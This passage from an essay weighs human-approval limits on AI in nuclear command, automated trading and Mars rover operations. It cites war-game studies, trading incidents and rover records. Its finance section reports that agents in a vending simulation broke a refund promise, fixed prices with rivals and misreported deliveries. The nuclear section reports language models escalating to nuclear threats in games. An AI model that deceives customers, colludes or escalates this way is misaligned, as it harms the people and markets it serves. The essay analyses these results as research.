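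GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with a fixed last turn. Its median peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of strategic attack. One explanation is that restraint on a known last turn brings no later benefit. If so, shortening an AI system's planning horizon could make it more dangerous in a crisis. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, and Claude's median peak was about the same with and without deadlines.

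In August, a larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

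These rates are much lower than Payne's, but the two studies measure different things. Payne's models had many turns to cross a threshold and faced an opponent who was also escalating, while each answer in the benchmark was a single decision.

### What a game can show about a crisis

The rules of a game can produce much of the escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a contest over an invented resource in which only one country has nuclear weapons. If that country launches them, it destroys its opponent and wins, with no retaliation, allies or public opinion to consider. All of Payne's games ended with a winner and a loser, so settling brought little reward.

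Models also seem to treat a game differently from a real war. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* used an academic game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), models assessed this year's war in Iran from the news available at the time and judged a nuclear detonation highly unlikely but nuclear threats plausible. However, they were forecasting other people's decisions rather than making the decisions themselves.

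Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether the models were more warlike than people would have been under the same rules. An earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, which simulated a US–China crisis, did include people. According to Payne, the models in that experiment were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

The best-supported finding is that the models are inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed for just 43% of the questions. They also report that some models in the invented-resource game recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Inconsistency can also help designers. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) substantially reduced escalation in an earlier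 war game with two simple interventions.

Staff who use a model only for advice can ask it the same question five times and notice that the answers differ, but if the model has authority to launch, its first answer may be the only one that matters. The games are therefore better evidence against giving models that authority than against consulting them. They provide little evidence about what is lost by withholding that authority, because nobody seems to have run the same crises with a person approving each of the model's moves.

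AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that AI does not have the role such studies give it, and never will, because nuclear use will always be a political decision. Jensen and colleagues accept that people will decide, but point out that models may still shape the assessments and options those people receive.

### What governments have pledged

Human control of nuclear launch is probably the strictest limit on military AI that major powers have endorsed. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan as having made some statement supporting it. Israel and North Korea are not on the list. Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers.

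On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement of principle did not define control or provide a way to verify it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have readily disavowed machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but have not yet formally committed to renouncing them.

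In September 2026 two American lawmakers urged President Trump to get a commitment from Xi on nuclear launch, according to IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the result in different ways:

| | What it covers | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
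| China's account, November 2026 | AI in general should stay under human control | Written, as a remark by Xi |
| US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Television interview |
| Declaration by Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin, November 2026 | Nuclear war "must never be fought", and a dialogue on nuclear risks | Joint written text, with nothing on AI |

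Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives China's account of the talks and does not mention military or nuclear decisions in connection with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives Bessent's account. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The difference matters because a rule covering any military decision would seem to forbid the automatic mode on a warship's gun. No written statement after the talks included the agreement he described.

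The full text of the three-way declaration, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), sets no date for the dialogue. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The 2024 sentence therefore still seems to be the clearest statement on nuclear launch that Washington and Beijing have both put in writing.

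The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. The pledge covers only decision-making. A state could keep the pledge and still use software to determine whether an attack is under way, and a president with a few minutes and no other information might have little choice but to accept the result.

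### Does the limit weaken deterrence?

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can arrive in less than 15. Officers must detect the launch, confirm it and reach the president, who may then have only a few minutes to decide. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier weapons were shortening this time so much that an attack might destroy the leadership before it could respond. A rival who believed this was possible might be tempted to attack. They proposed that the United States consider an AI-based system to detect an attack and direct a response leaders had chosen beforehand.

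Automating retaliation could also make a nuclear threat more credible. A rival may doubt that a president would order millions of deaths after the country was already lost, but an automated system would launch regardless. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which found that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

The Soviet Union built a partly automated nuclear launch system in the 1980s. Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, looks for signs of nuclear explosions on home territory and checks whether it can still reach the military command. If it detects explosions and cannot reach the command, it can pass launch authority to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew can then fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic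 version and rejected it, leaving the last step to the officers in the bunker. Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?* therefore probably overstates the system's autonomy when it describes Perimeter as putting nuclear weapons under autonomous control.

Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely. Leaders who trust it can wait to see whether a warning is real, because retaliation will follow even if they die.

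The main argument against full automation is the history of false alarms. In November 1979 a training program made American screens show a large Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another alarm. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false, and the cause turned out to be sunlight reflecting off clouds.

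Pacific Research Institute argues that an AI-controlled system in Petrov's place would almost certainly have launched. Requiring ground radar to confirm the attack might have prevented the launch, because the radar detected nothing. But designers can write such checks only for failures they foresee, and nobody had foreseen that clouds could cause a false alarm.

An example with invented numbers shows how reliable the automation would have to be. Suppose a rival has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of attempting a surprise attack on the leadership, and automatic retaliation would deter every such attempt. If a false alarm passes all the system's checks once in 1,000 years on average, automation starts ten nuclear wars for each one it prevents. It would break even only if the false launch rate were as low as 1 in 10,000 a year, and no test could establish that the rate was that low.

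States can also secure retaliation without automating the decision. Submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack, so a government that has them doesn't need to fire within minutes. British prime ministers write sealed orders for the submarine commanders to open if the government is destroyed. Leaving the decision to people does little to weaken deterrence as long as the submarines stay hidden. Better sensors could make them easier to find, and AI may help to build those sensors.

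AI can give a president more time to think without making the decision, for example by recognising a false alarm two minutes sooner. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list greater confidence in warnings among the possible benefits of new commercial technology, and new pathways to nuclear use among the risks.

### Two rivals and one limit

A limit that costs little by itself can still be hard to keep if a rival may drop its own. Suppose countries A and B both require human approval before their forces respond to an attack, and each values the present situation at 10 points. Dropping the limit makes a country's forces faster. If only one drops it, that country gains 4 points of military advantage and the other loses 4. If both drop it, the advantages cancel out. Each system without a limit also makes accidental war more likely, which costs both countries 3 points. In each cell below, A's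 result comes first:

| | B keeps its limit | B drops its limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its limit | 10, 10 | 3, 11 |
| A drops its limit | 11, 3 | 4, 4 |

If B keeps its limit, A gets 11 points by dropping its own and 10 by keeping it. If B drops its limit, A gets 4 by dropping and 3 by keeping. So A does better by dropping its limit whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 4, although both would prefer the 10 they started with. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen without either country being reckless or mistaken, because each gains 1 point by dropping its limit, even though doing so lowers the other's score by 7.

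Verification can change this. Suppose inspectors have a chance *p* of discovering that A has secretly dropped its limit, and that if they do, B drops its own before A can use the advantage. A gets 4 if caught and 11 if not, an average of 11 − 7*p*. That is worse than the 10 it gets when both keep their limits whenever *p* is more than one in seven, so even mediocre inspection would be enough. If inspectors also wrongly accuse an honest country 10% of the time, and the agreement then collapses, the share of real violations they need to catch rises to about 23%.

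Limits on software may be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but a requirement for human approval may be just a setting, like the switch on a Patriot battery, that officers can change after the inspectors leave. Inspectors who could examine the command system closely enough to be sure of the requirement might also learn how to disable the system. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this conflict between transparency and security prevents many agreements.

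Partial measures might still help. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Perry World House thinks the pace of AI is a smaller obstacle than people often suppose, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly and an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years.

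No inspection is necessary if the limit also serves the country that keeps it. Suppose accidents with an automatic system mostly hurt its owner, costing the owner 5 points and the rival 3:

| | B keeps its limit | B drops its limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its limit | 10, 10 | 3, 9 |
| A drops its limit | 9, 3 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its limit, A now gets 10 by keeping its own and 9 by dropping it. If B drops its limit, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping it. Each country therefore keeps its limit out of self-interest, even if it thinks the other is cheating. The result changes because the owner's expected loss from accidents, 5, now exceeds the military advantage, 4.

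Nuclear launch is probably closer to the second table. A false launch would bring retaliation on the country that made it, and few leaders want a machine that can start a war without them. That would explain why seven governments have made the pledge even though they have no way to check one another. It would also mean that the pledge changes little, since most of those governments would have kept people in control anyway. For drones and missile defence, mistakes do less harm to the owner and speed matters more, so the first table is a better guide. A promise about these systems made in a television interview is unlikely to hold for long.

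## Financial markets: limits on automated trading and investment planning

Regulators and exchanges restrict what trading software may do, and they can impose the same limits on rival traders, whereas rival governments have no authority above them that can do this. Exchanges also record every order, so researchers can measure what some of the limits cost. Hardly any of these limits require a person to approve a trade.

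### Why traders automated early

A market maker offers all day to buy a share at, say, £9.99 and sell it at £10.01, and earns the difference, called the bid–ask spread. Suppose news makes the share worth £10.10. Until the market maker cancels the old offer, anyone can buy at £10.01 and gain 9 pence a share at the market maker's expense. Everyone has seen the same news, so the money goes to whoever's message reaches the exchange first.

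Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured these races in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, using nine weeks of messages to the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, the messages include failed attempts, so they show who lost each race. A typical large company's share had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average race was worth about £2. Requiring a person's approval would end this kind of trading, because a person takes roughly a fifth of a second just to react to a light, at least 20,000 times as long as that margin.

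Most other trading decisions are also small, frequent and quick to show a result, which makes them easy to test and automate. Until the early 2000s, people on trading floors and desks handled most transactions. American markets produced about 5 million trades and quotes a day in 2000 and up to 5 million a second at peak times in 2012, as Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013) note in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* Aquilina and colleagues conclude that the move to electronic markets has made trading cheaper overall.

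### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. Its software lost more than $460 million in one morning, and *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the market's regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains how.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg, an old function in the router, had a counter that stopped it when the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left nothing to stop Power Peg, and did not retest it. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers,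 and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Over 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second. Knight unintentionally bought $3.5 billion of shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

People at Knight were monitoring the trading. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as soon as trading began, but their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the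 new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which spread the fault to them.

The missing check was an automatic one at the point where orders left the router. Nothing compared the orders going out with those coming in. The account that was filling up did have a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. If the positions grew at an even pace and the loss was proportional to their size, a working limit would have had roughly these effects:

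| Limit on unwanted positions | Time until trading stops | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1 second | $0.1 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

A busy broker could not operate with a $2 million limit on the whole firm, but even a very loose limit would have prevented most of the loss. A second technician could also have found the forgotten server before trading began. Both measures would have cost almost nothing compared with the loss they could have prevented. The comparison is rarely so clear for limits on weapons.

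An SEC rule already required such controls, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). None of this involved artificial intelligence. Power Peg did not plan or model the market, but it could spend billions of dollars without human approval.

### Limits that act without a person

Rule 15c3-5, which Knight broke, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that people may do these checks by hand only if they also handle the order by hand from start to finish. If an electronic system helps to execute the trade, the checks must be automatic, so regulators in effect decided that a person in the loop was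 not a sufficient safeguard.

Each check takes a little time, and a delay of a few millionths of a second can let another trader's order arrive first. Before the rule, some brokers let fast clients send orders to an exchange without checking them, a practice called naked access. Brokers that ran checks risked losing those clients to brokers that didn't. The rule applies to every broker, so obeying it no longer puts a broker at a disadvantage.

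Trading firms in the European Union must limit the price, value and volume of each order, the number of messages they send, and how often a strategy can repeat itself. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override alone, from soft blocks, which give a warning that the trader can dismiss.

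In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's financial regulators, the bank's hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it, but the trader was able to dismiss a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. An algorithm then sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and share prices in the Nordic countries briefly crashed.

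Hard blocks work only if firms set them sensibly. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, lists firms that set limits at unreasonable levels for their business or had no proper procedure to ensure that temporary increases expired.

Position limits cap how much a trader may hold, whatever the size of each order. A kill switch cancels some or all of a firm's unfilled orders at once. *RTS 6* (2015), an EU technical standard, requires one. The switch works only if the firm knows which program placed each order, and someone still has to decide to use it. It also leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought.

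Trading halts apply to everyone. Trading in an American share pauses for five minutes if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average, according to the SEC's investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. A market-wide fall of 7% or 13% normally halts all trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day, according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020). A halt gives people time to find out what is happening, whereas automated trading is too fast for them to do so by approving each trade.

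Halts can also do harm, because traders who expect one may rush to sell before it begins. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts with much tighter thresholds of 5% and 7%. The halts closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended them.

### Canada's message fee and London's speed races

On 1 April 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging for every message sent to an exchange, including cancelled orders, having previously charged only for trades. Malinova and colleagues compared March with April for 248 companies on the Toronto Stock Exchange. The fee was about $0.00022 a message. The heaviest users averaged 250,000 messages a day, which would have cost each only about $55 a day, but nobody knew the rate beforehand. Malinova and colleagues think this uncertainty made traders cautious.

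Message traffic fell by about 30% and bid–ask spreads widened by 9%. Market makers who update their offers less often are more likely to trade at an outdated price, so they ask for a wider margin. The quoted cost of one side of a trade rose by about half a basis point (0.005%), or 50 cents on $10,000.

The fee moved money between investors as well as making markets less efficient. Small investors did not pay a significantly higher spread when they traded immediately, but they earned less on orders they left waiting at a fixed price. Large institutions' same-day returns on immediate orders almost doubled. *Do High-Frequency Traders Improve your Implementation Shortfall?* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2020) studied the same fee and found higher costs for small trades by people with no special information and lower costs for large, well-informed trades.

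This evidence comes closer than most to comparing the same system with and without a limit, because the traders and companies stayed the same. But Malinova and colleagues had no comparison market without the fee, so another change in April could have contributed. They adjusted for volatility in American markets, and they report that a later study of a smaller Canadian exchange, covering 19 months, also found wider spreads.

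The London data suggests that a different limit on speed would make trading cheaper. Aquilina and colleagues found that race profits amounted to 0.53 basis points of all trading outside the races. The average spread was just over 3 basis points, so ending the races would cut trading costs by about 17%. They estimated that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the races across the world's share markets. An exchange could end the races by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and executing them together at a single price, so that a trader would gain nothing by arriving a millionth of a second earlier.

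London never made that change, so the 17% is calculated from the profits of races rather than measured. The data is also 11 years old. The two studies are compatible because Canada's fee made it more expensive for market makers to protect themselves from faster traders, whereas collecting orders would remove most of the need for that protection. Much of the value of speed in these races comes from beating other traders, so a limit that slows everyone equally can leave the market as a whole better off.

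### What carries over to AI agents

Market limits restrict how fast, how much and at what price a program trades, but they hardly constrain its judgement. They would stop an AI agent that repeated Knight's mistake as well as they would stop older software, but not an agent that bought the wrong company in sensible amounts. A position limit would still cap that agent's losses if it did not borrow, and nobody would need to understand its reasoning to set the limit.

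Some limits would need tightening. ESMA warns that traders must not get around a hard block by splitting a large order into small ones. An AI agent trying to complete an order might do this without being programmed to, so the block has to apply to the total across orders and accounts. ESMA also wants firms to retest software after retraining it, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major untested change.

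Limits are also unusually easy to set in financial markets. Every share has a current price, so software can detect within moments that an order is far too large or expensive. An agent that pays suppliers or signs contracts may make a bad deal that looks normal for months. A spending cap and a list of approved recipients would still work for such an agent, but there is no exchange to halt its deals while people sort out the mistake.

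### Advice and authority over a client's money

Long-term investment leaves plenty of time for a person to decide. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish AI agents that advise people in a market from agents that carry out the whole task for them. An agent that must get approval for each investment counts as an adviser, even if it does all the analysis.

Requiring a client to approve trades costs little if the client answers. Suppose an agent proposes moving $100,000 from cash into shares that should earn five percentage points more a year. A two-week delay costs about $190 on average. If the client never replies, the loss is about $5,000 a year.

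People often don't respond when given a choice. Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001) studied an American company's pension plan. When new employees had to sign up, 49% had joined after a few months to a year or so. After the company began to enrol people unless they objected, 86% of employees with similar lengths of service were members. This change is much like moving a person from in the loop to on the loop. But most of those enrolled automatically kept the plan's low default contribution rate and cautious default fund, so they also left a poor default uncorrected.

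Clients also make costly decisions themselves. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) studied more than 66,000 American households from 1991 to 1996. The most active traders earned 11.4% a year while the market returned 17.9%. Over five years at those rates, $100,000 would grow to $172,000 for the active traders and $228,000 in the market. That gap overstates what requiring client approval would cost, because a client who only approves or rejects a good adviser's proposals has fewer ways to go wrong.

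Clients also know things that an agent doesn't, such as a plan to buy a house next year. Shahidi and colleagues argue that delegation is easier where preferences are simple. A house seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about schools, commuting, layout and much else. An investor could settle the complicated part once, by approving a plan and its limits, and then let the agent make the routine trades. Officers do something similar when they write firing rules for Aegis in advance, though an investor has far longer to correct a bad rule.

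### AI agents that run a business or invest

Tests suggest that agents with full authority can do well on average but very badly in their worst runs. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in February 2025, a language model runs a simulated vending machine for months. It starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, but its worst run ended with less than the initial $500. Every model failed in some runs, for example after acting as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't.

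Newer models earn more. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a one-year version. It also promised a customer a refund but kept the money, and arranged with competing machines to fix prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, which makes this behaviour less surprising. A spending cap would not have prevented the broken promise or the price-fixing.

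Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude run a small real shop in Anthropic's office. In spring 2025 the shop lost money, partly because Claude gave discounts to anyone who asked and sold goods below cost. By December Anthropic reported that the shop was mostly profitable, and credited much of the improvement to requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. This limit on the agent seems to have raised the shop's earnings, but Anthropic had also switched to newer models, so the effect of the requirement alone is uncertain.

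The evidence from real investments is weaker. In October 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives unattended. After 17 days, Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and GPT-5 had lost more than 60%. Each model traded only once, for a short time and with borrowed money, so the results are poor evidence of skill. When Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested trading strategies based on language models on two decades of past prices for more than 100 shares, the advantages reported in earlier studies largely disappeared. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose and took too much risk when they fell.

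All of these models are now old. None of the tests compared an agent acting alone with the same agent needing a person's approval for its decisions. That comparison would be easy to run in a simulated business, where a month takes hours and a bankruptcy does no real harm.

### When many agents act alike

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central banking conference that relying on a human in the loop for all actions by AI agents was "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026) reports that the Bank is researching kill switches for AI agents. In June the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, called on financial institutions to build safeguards against AI risks, according to PYMNTS's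 *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026).

Warnings about AI agents in finance are mostly about what they may soon do. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said in a speech in Frankfurt that most current uses of AI in finance involved limited autonomy. But it also reports that agents were starting to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies, and that firms relying on similar models might all react in the same way.

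Agents that run similar models are more likely to sell at the same time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten firms each have an agent that responds to bad news by selling $100 million of shares one time in five. On average, they sell a total of $200 million. If the agents decide independently, all ten sell together about once in 10 million such events. If they all run the same model on the same information, this happens one time in five. The average is unchanged, but a market that can easily absorb $200 million of sales may not have enough buyers for $1 billion.

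Something similar happened in August 2007, before language models, when several funds that traded by computer suffered large losses within days of each other. Khandani and Lo's *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* attributes the losses to one or more funds selling quickly while others held similar portfolios. The funds had come to hold much the same shares even though each had its own software and managers.

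The Bank of England is using simulations to test whether AI agents would herd in this way and deepen a sell-off, Breeden told Parliament in a letter (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In March its Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). By November the committee was warning that agents responding to similar information could amplify volatility and put pressure on firms' access to cash (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

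A firm's own limits do little to prevent herding, because each firm's sale may be well within its limit. Human approval would help if the people approving trades disagreed with the model for different reasons, or took different amounts of time and so spread out the selling. It would help much less if they all accepted the same recommendation. Trading halts respond to the market price, so they still work when every firm has obeyed its own rules. A kill switch that stopped every agent at once would be riskier, because in a falling market it would also stop the agents that were buying.

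## Mars rovers and robot laboratories: experiments without a person at each step

A trading firm can stop its software within seconds, but an order to stop a Mars rover takes minutes to arrive. NASA has therefore let its rovers make more and more decisions by themselves, and its engineers have published detailed records of the results. In a robot laboratory, a scientist could approve every experiment, so the owners can choose how much to leave to the machines.

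### Why nobody steers a rover live

Mars is on average about 225 million km from Earth, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), published by JPL, the Californian laboratory that runs NASA's rovers. A radio signal takes 12.5 minutes to cover that distance. If a driver on Earth saw a boulder on a screen and ordered Perseverance to stop, the order would arrive 25 minutes after the camera took the picture. At its top speed of 4.2 cm a second, the rover could have gone another 63 m by then.

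Rovers also have no permanent link to Earth. *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017) describes the daily cycle of Curiosity, which landed in 2012. The rover receives a plan in the Martian morning, carries it out and sends back data through an orbiter. The team on Earth studies the data, then writes and tests the next day's plan. But the team works only in the daytime, and a Martian day, or sol, is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth, so the two schedules drift out of step. On 41% of Curiosity's sols, late data restricted what the team could ask the rover to do.

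Suppose a rover meets an obstacle every 20 m and has three hours a sol for driving, at 80 m an hour. These are roughly Perseverance's driving time and speed during a long drive in 2022. The distance it covers depends on how it gets past the obstacles:

| At each obstacle, the rover | Distance per sol | Sols to drive 5 km |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the next day's plan | 20 m | 250 |
| Asks Earth over an imaginary permanent link (25 minutes for the signals, 5 for the decision) | 80 m | 63 |
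| Finds its own way | 240 m | 21 |

Even with a perfect link, the signal delay and the time people take to decide would cut the rover's distance by two-thirds. In practice, people can plan a way around any obstacle they can see in the rover's latest pictures. They usually direct the first stretch of a drive, up to 30 m. At 30 m a sol, 5 km would take 167 sols.

### What self-driving has gained

Perseverance's navigation software, AutoNav, builds a map of the ground from pairs of camera images and picks a path around obstacles towards a point that people have chosen. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 drive in which the rover covered 5,063 m in 31 sols. AutoNav planned 94.8% of that distance. Opportunity, the fastest earlier rover over 5 km, took 96 sols, and Curiosity took 240.

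That comparison exaggerates the value of autonomy. The team paused most of its science and cancelled some radio contacts to leave more time for driving. The older rovers could also steer themselves, but their slow computers made them stop for about two minutes at each step, and Curiosity had damaged wheels.

It is fairer to compare Perseverance's own drives with and without AutoNav. With AutoNav, planners expected 200 to 250 m a sol on good ground, about seven or eight times the 30 m that people usually direct. But *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance has driven as far as 93 m in one sol on a fixed path sent from Earth. The distance expected with AutoNav is only two to three times that record.

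Published figures for the share of driving the rover does itself should also be read with care. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that AutoNav evaluated 88% of the 17.7 km the rover drove in its first Martian year. Opportunity's software had evaluated 2.4 km in 14 years. Maimone and colleagues put the autonomous share at over 90% by December 2025, but in their breakdown the rover was free to steer around obstacles for only 75% of the distance. For another 23%, it followed a fixed path sent from Earth. The 90% figure probably includes stretches where the software mapped the ground but was not allowed to change the route.

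On 11 October 2026, Perseverance broke Opportunity's record for the longest distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026). It had driven 45.22 km in five and a half years, while Opportunity took almost 15 years to drive nearly as far (collectSPACE, *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world*, 2026).

### Choosing rocks without asking

After a drive, a rover often has hours of daylight left in a place that nobody on Earth has seen. Curiosity's ChemCam instrument vaporises a tiny spot of rock with a laser and identifies the elements from the light given off. Before 2016, the team sometimes used these hours to fire the laser at a preset angle, hoping to hit something useful. A scientist says in JPL's *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science* that the laser hit soil half the time.

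Software called AEGIS, unrelated to the Navy's combat system, now aims ChemCam. It finds rocks in a camera image, discards any that would be unsafe to target, and ranks the rest by criteria that scientists have set, such as size and brightness. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) reports that in tests on 2.5 km of new ground, the software picked the most desired material more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected from blind pointing. JPL reports that over a longer period the rates were above 86% for AEGIS and below 20% for blind pointing.

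This is close to comparing the same machine with and without a limit, although the rate for blind pointing is an estimate. The laser's average output also rose 22%, from 255 to 311 shots a sol. By May 2026 AEGIS had chosen 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for Perseverance. At one stop, AEGIS data showed that the rocks lacked the chemistry the team wanted, so the rover moved on without using a sampling cycle.

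Scientists could probably choose rocks at least as well, but they would need the pictures first, and the rover might spend a sol waiting. Gaines and colleagues examined 67 sols from three of Curiosity's campaigns. On 12 of them, the rover made little progress because it had driven somewhere new and the team had no data from there. They estimated that Curiosity had enough unused time and energy for about 200 more hours of work, or three hours a sol. Some of it went unused because people could not write detailed plans fast enough, so limited human capacity held the rover back even without a formal approval step.

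### When the rover doesn't know where it is

Perseverance estimates its position by tracking features in its images, and small errors can add up to as much as 35 m on a long drive. During the 2022 campaign it once stopped after 14 m because its route ran between two crater rims that people had marked as off limits, and its position estimate had become too uncertain to guarantee that it would avoid them. People then had to match its images to a map made from orbit to locate it, which can take a day or more.

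Since February 2026 the rover has been able to find its own position to within 25 cm in about two minutes, according to NASA. The team first tested the method on data from 264 earlier stops, and it was right every time. The computer that runs it has some damaged memory, so it repeats the calculation, and the rover uses the answer only if the results agree. This automatic check has replaced a human one and takes minutes instead of a day.

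### The routes that Claude planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 m and 246 m along routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned from orbital images. Claude wrote the commands and set the waypoints, the points between which AutoNav steers. Engineers ran the plans through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables, and they made small changes, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers adjusted the route there.

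Claude had little autonomy, because people checked everything before it was sent to Mars. The engineers estimate that this way of working will halve the time needed to plan a route. Two successful drives are too few to show how often Claude would make a dangerous mistake, especially since AutoNav was steering around obstacles along the way. The approval delayed the rover very little, since it would have waited until morning for its plan anyway.

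### What the ground team keeps for itself

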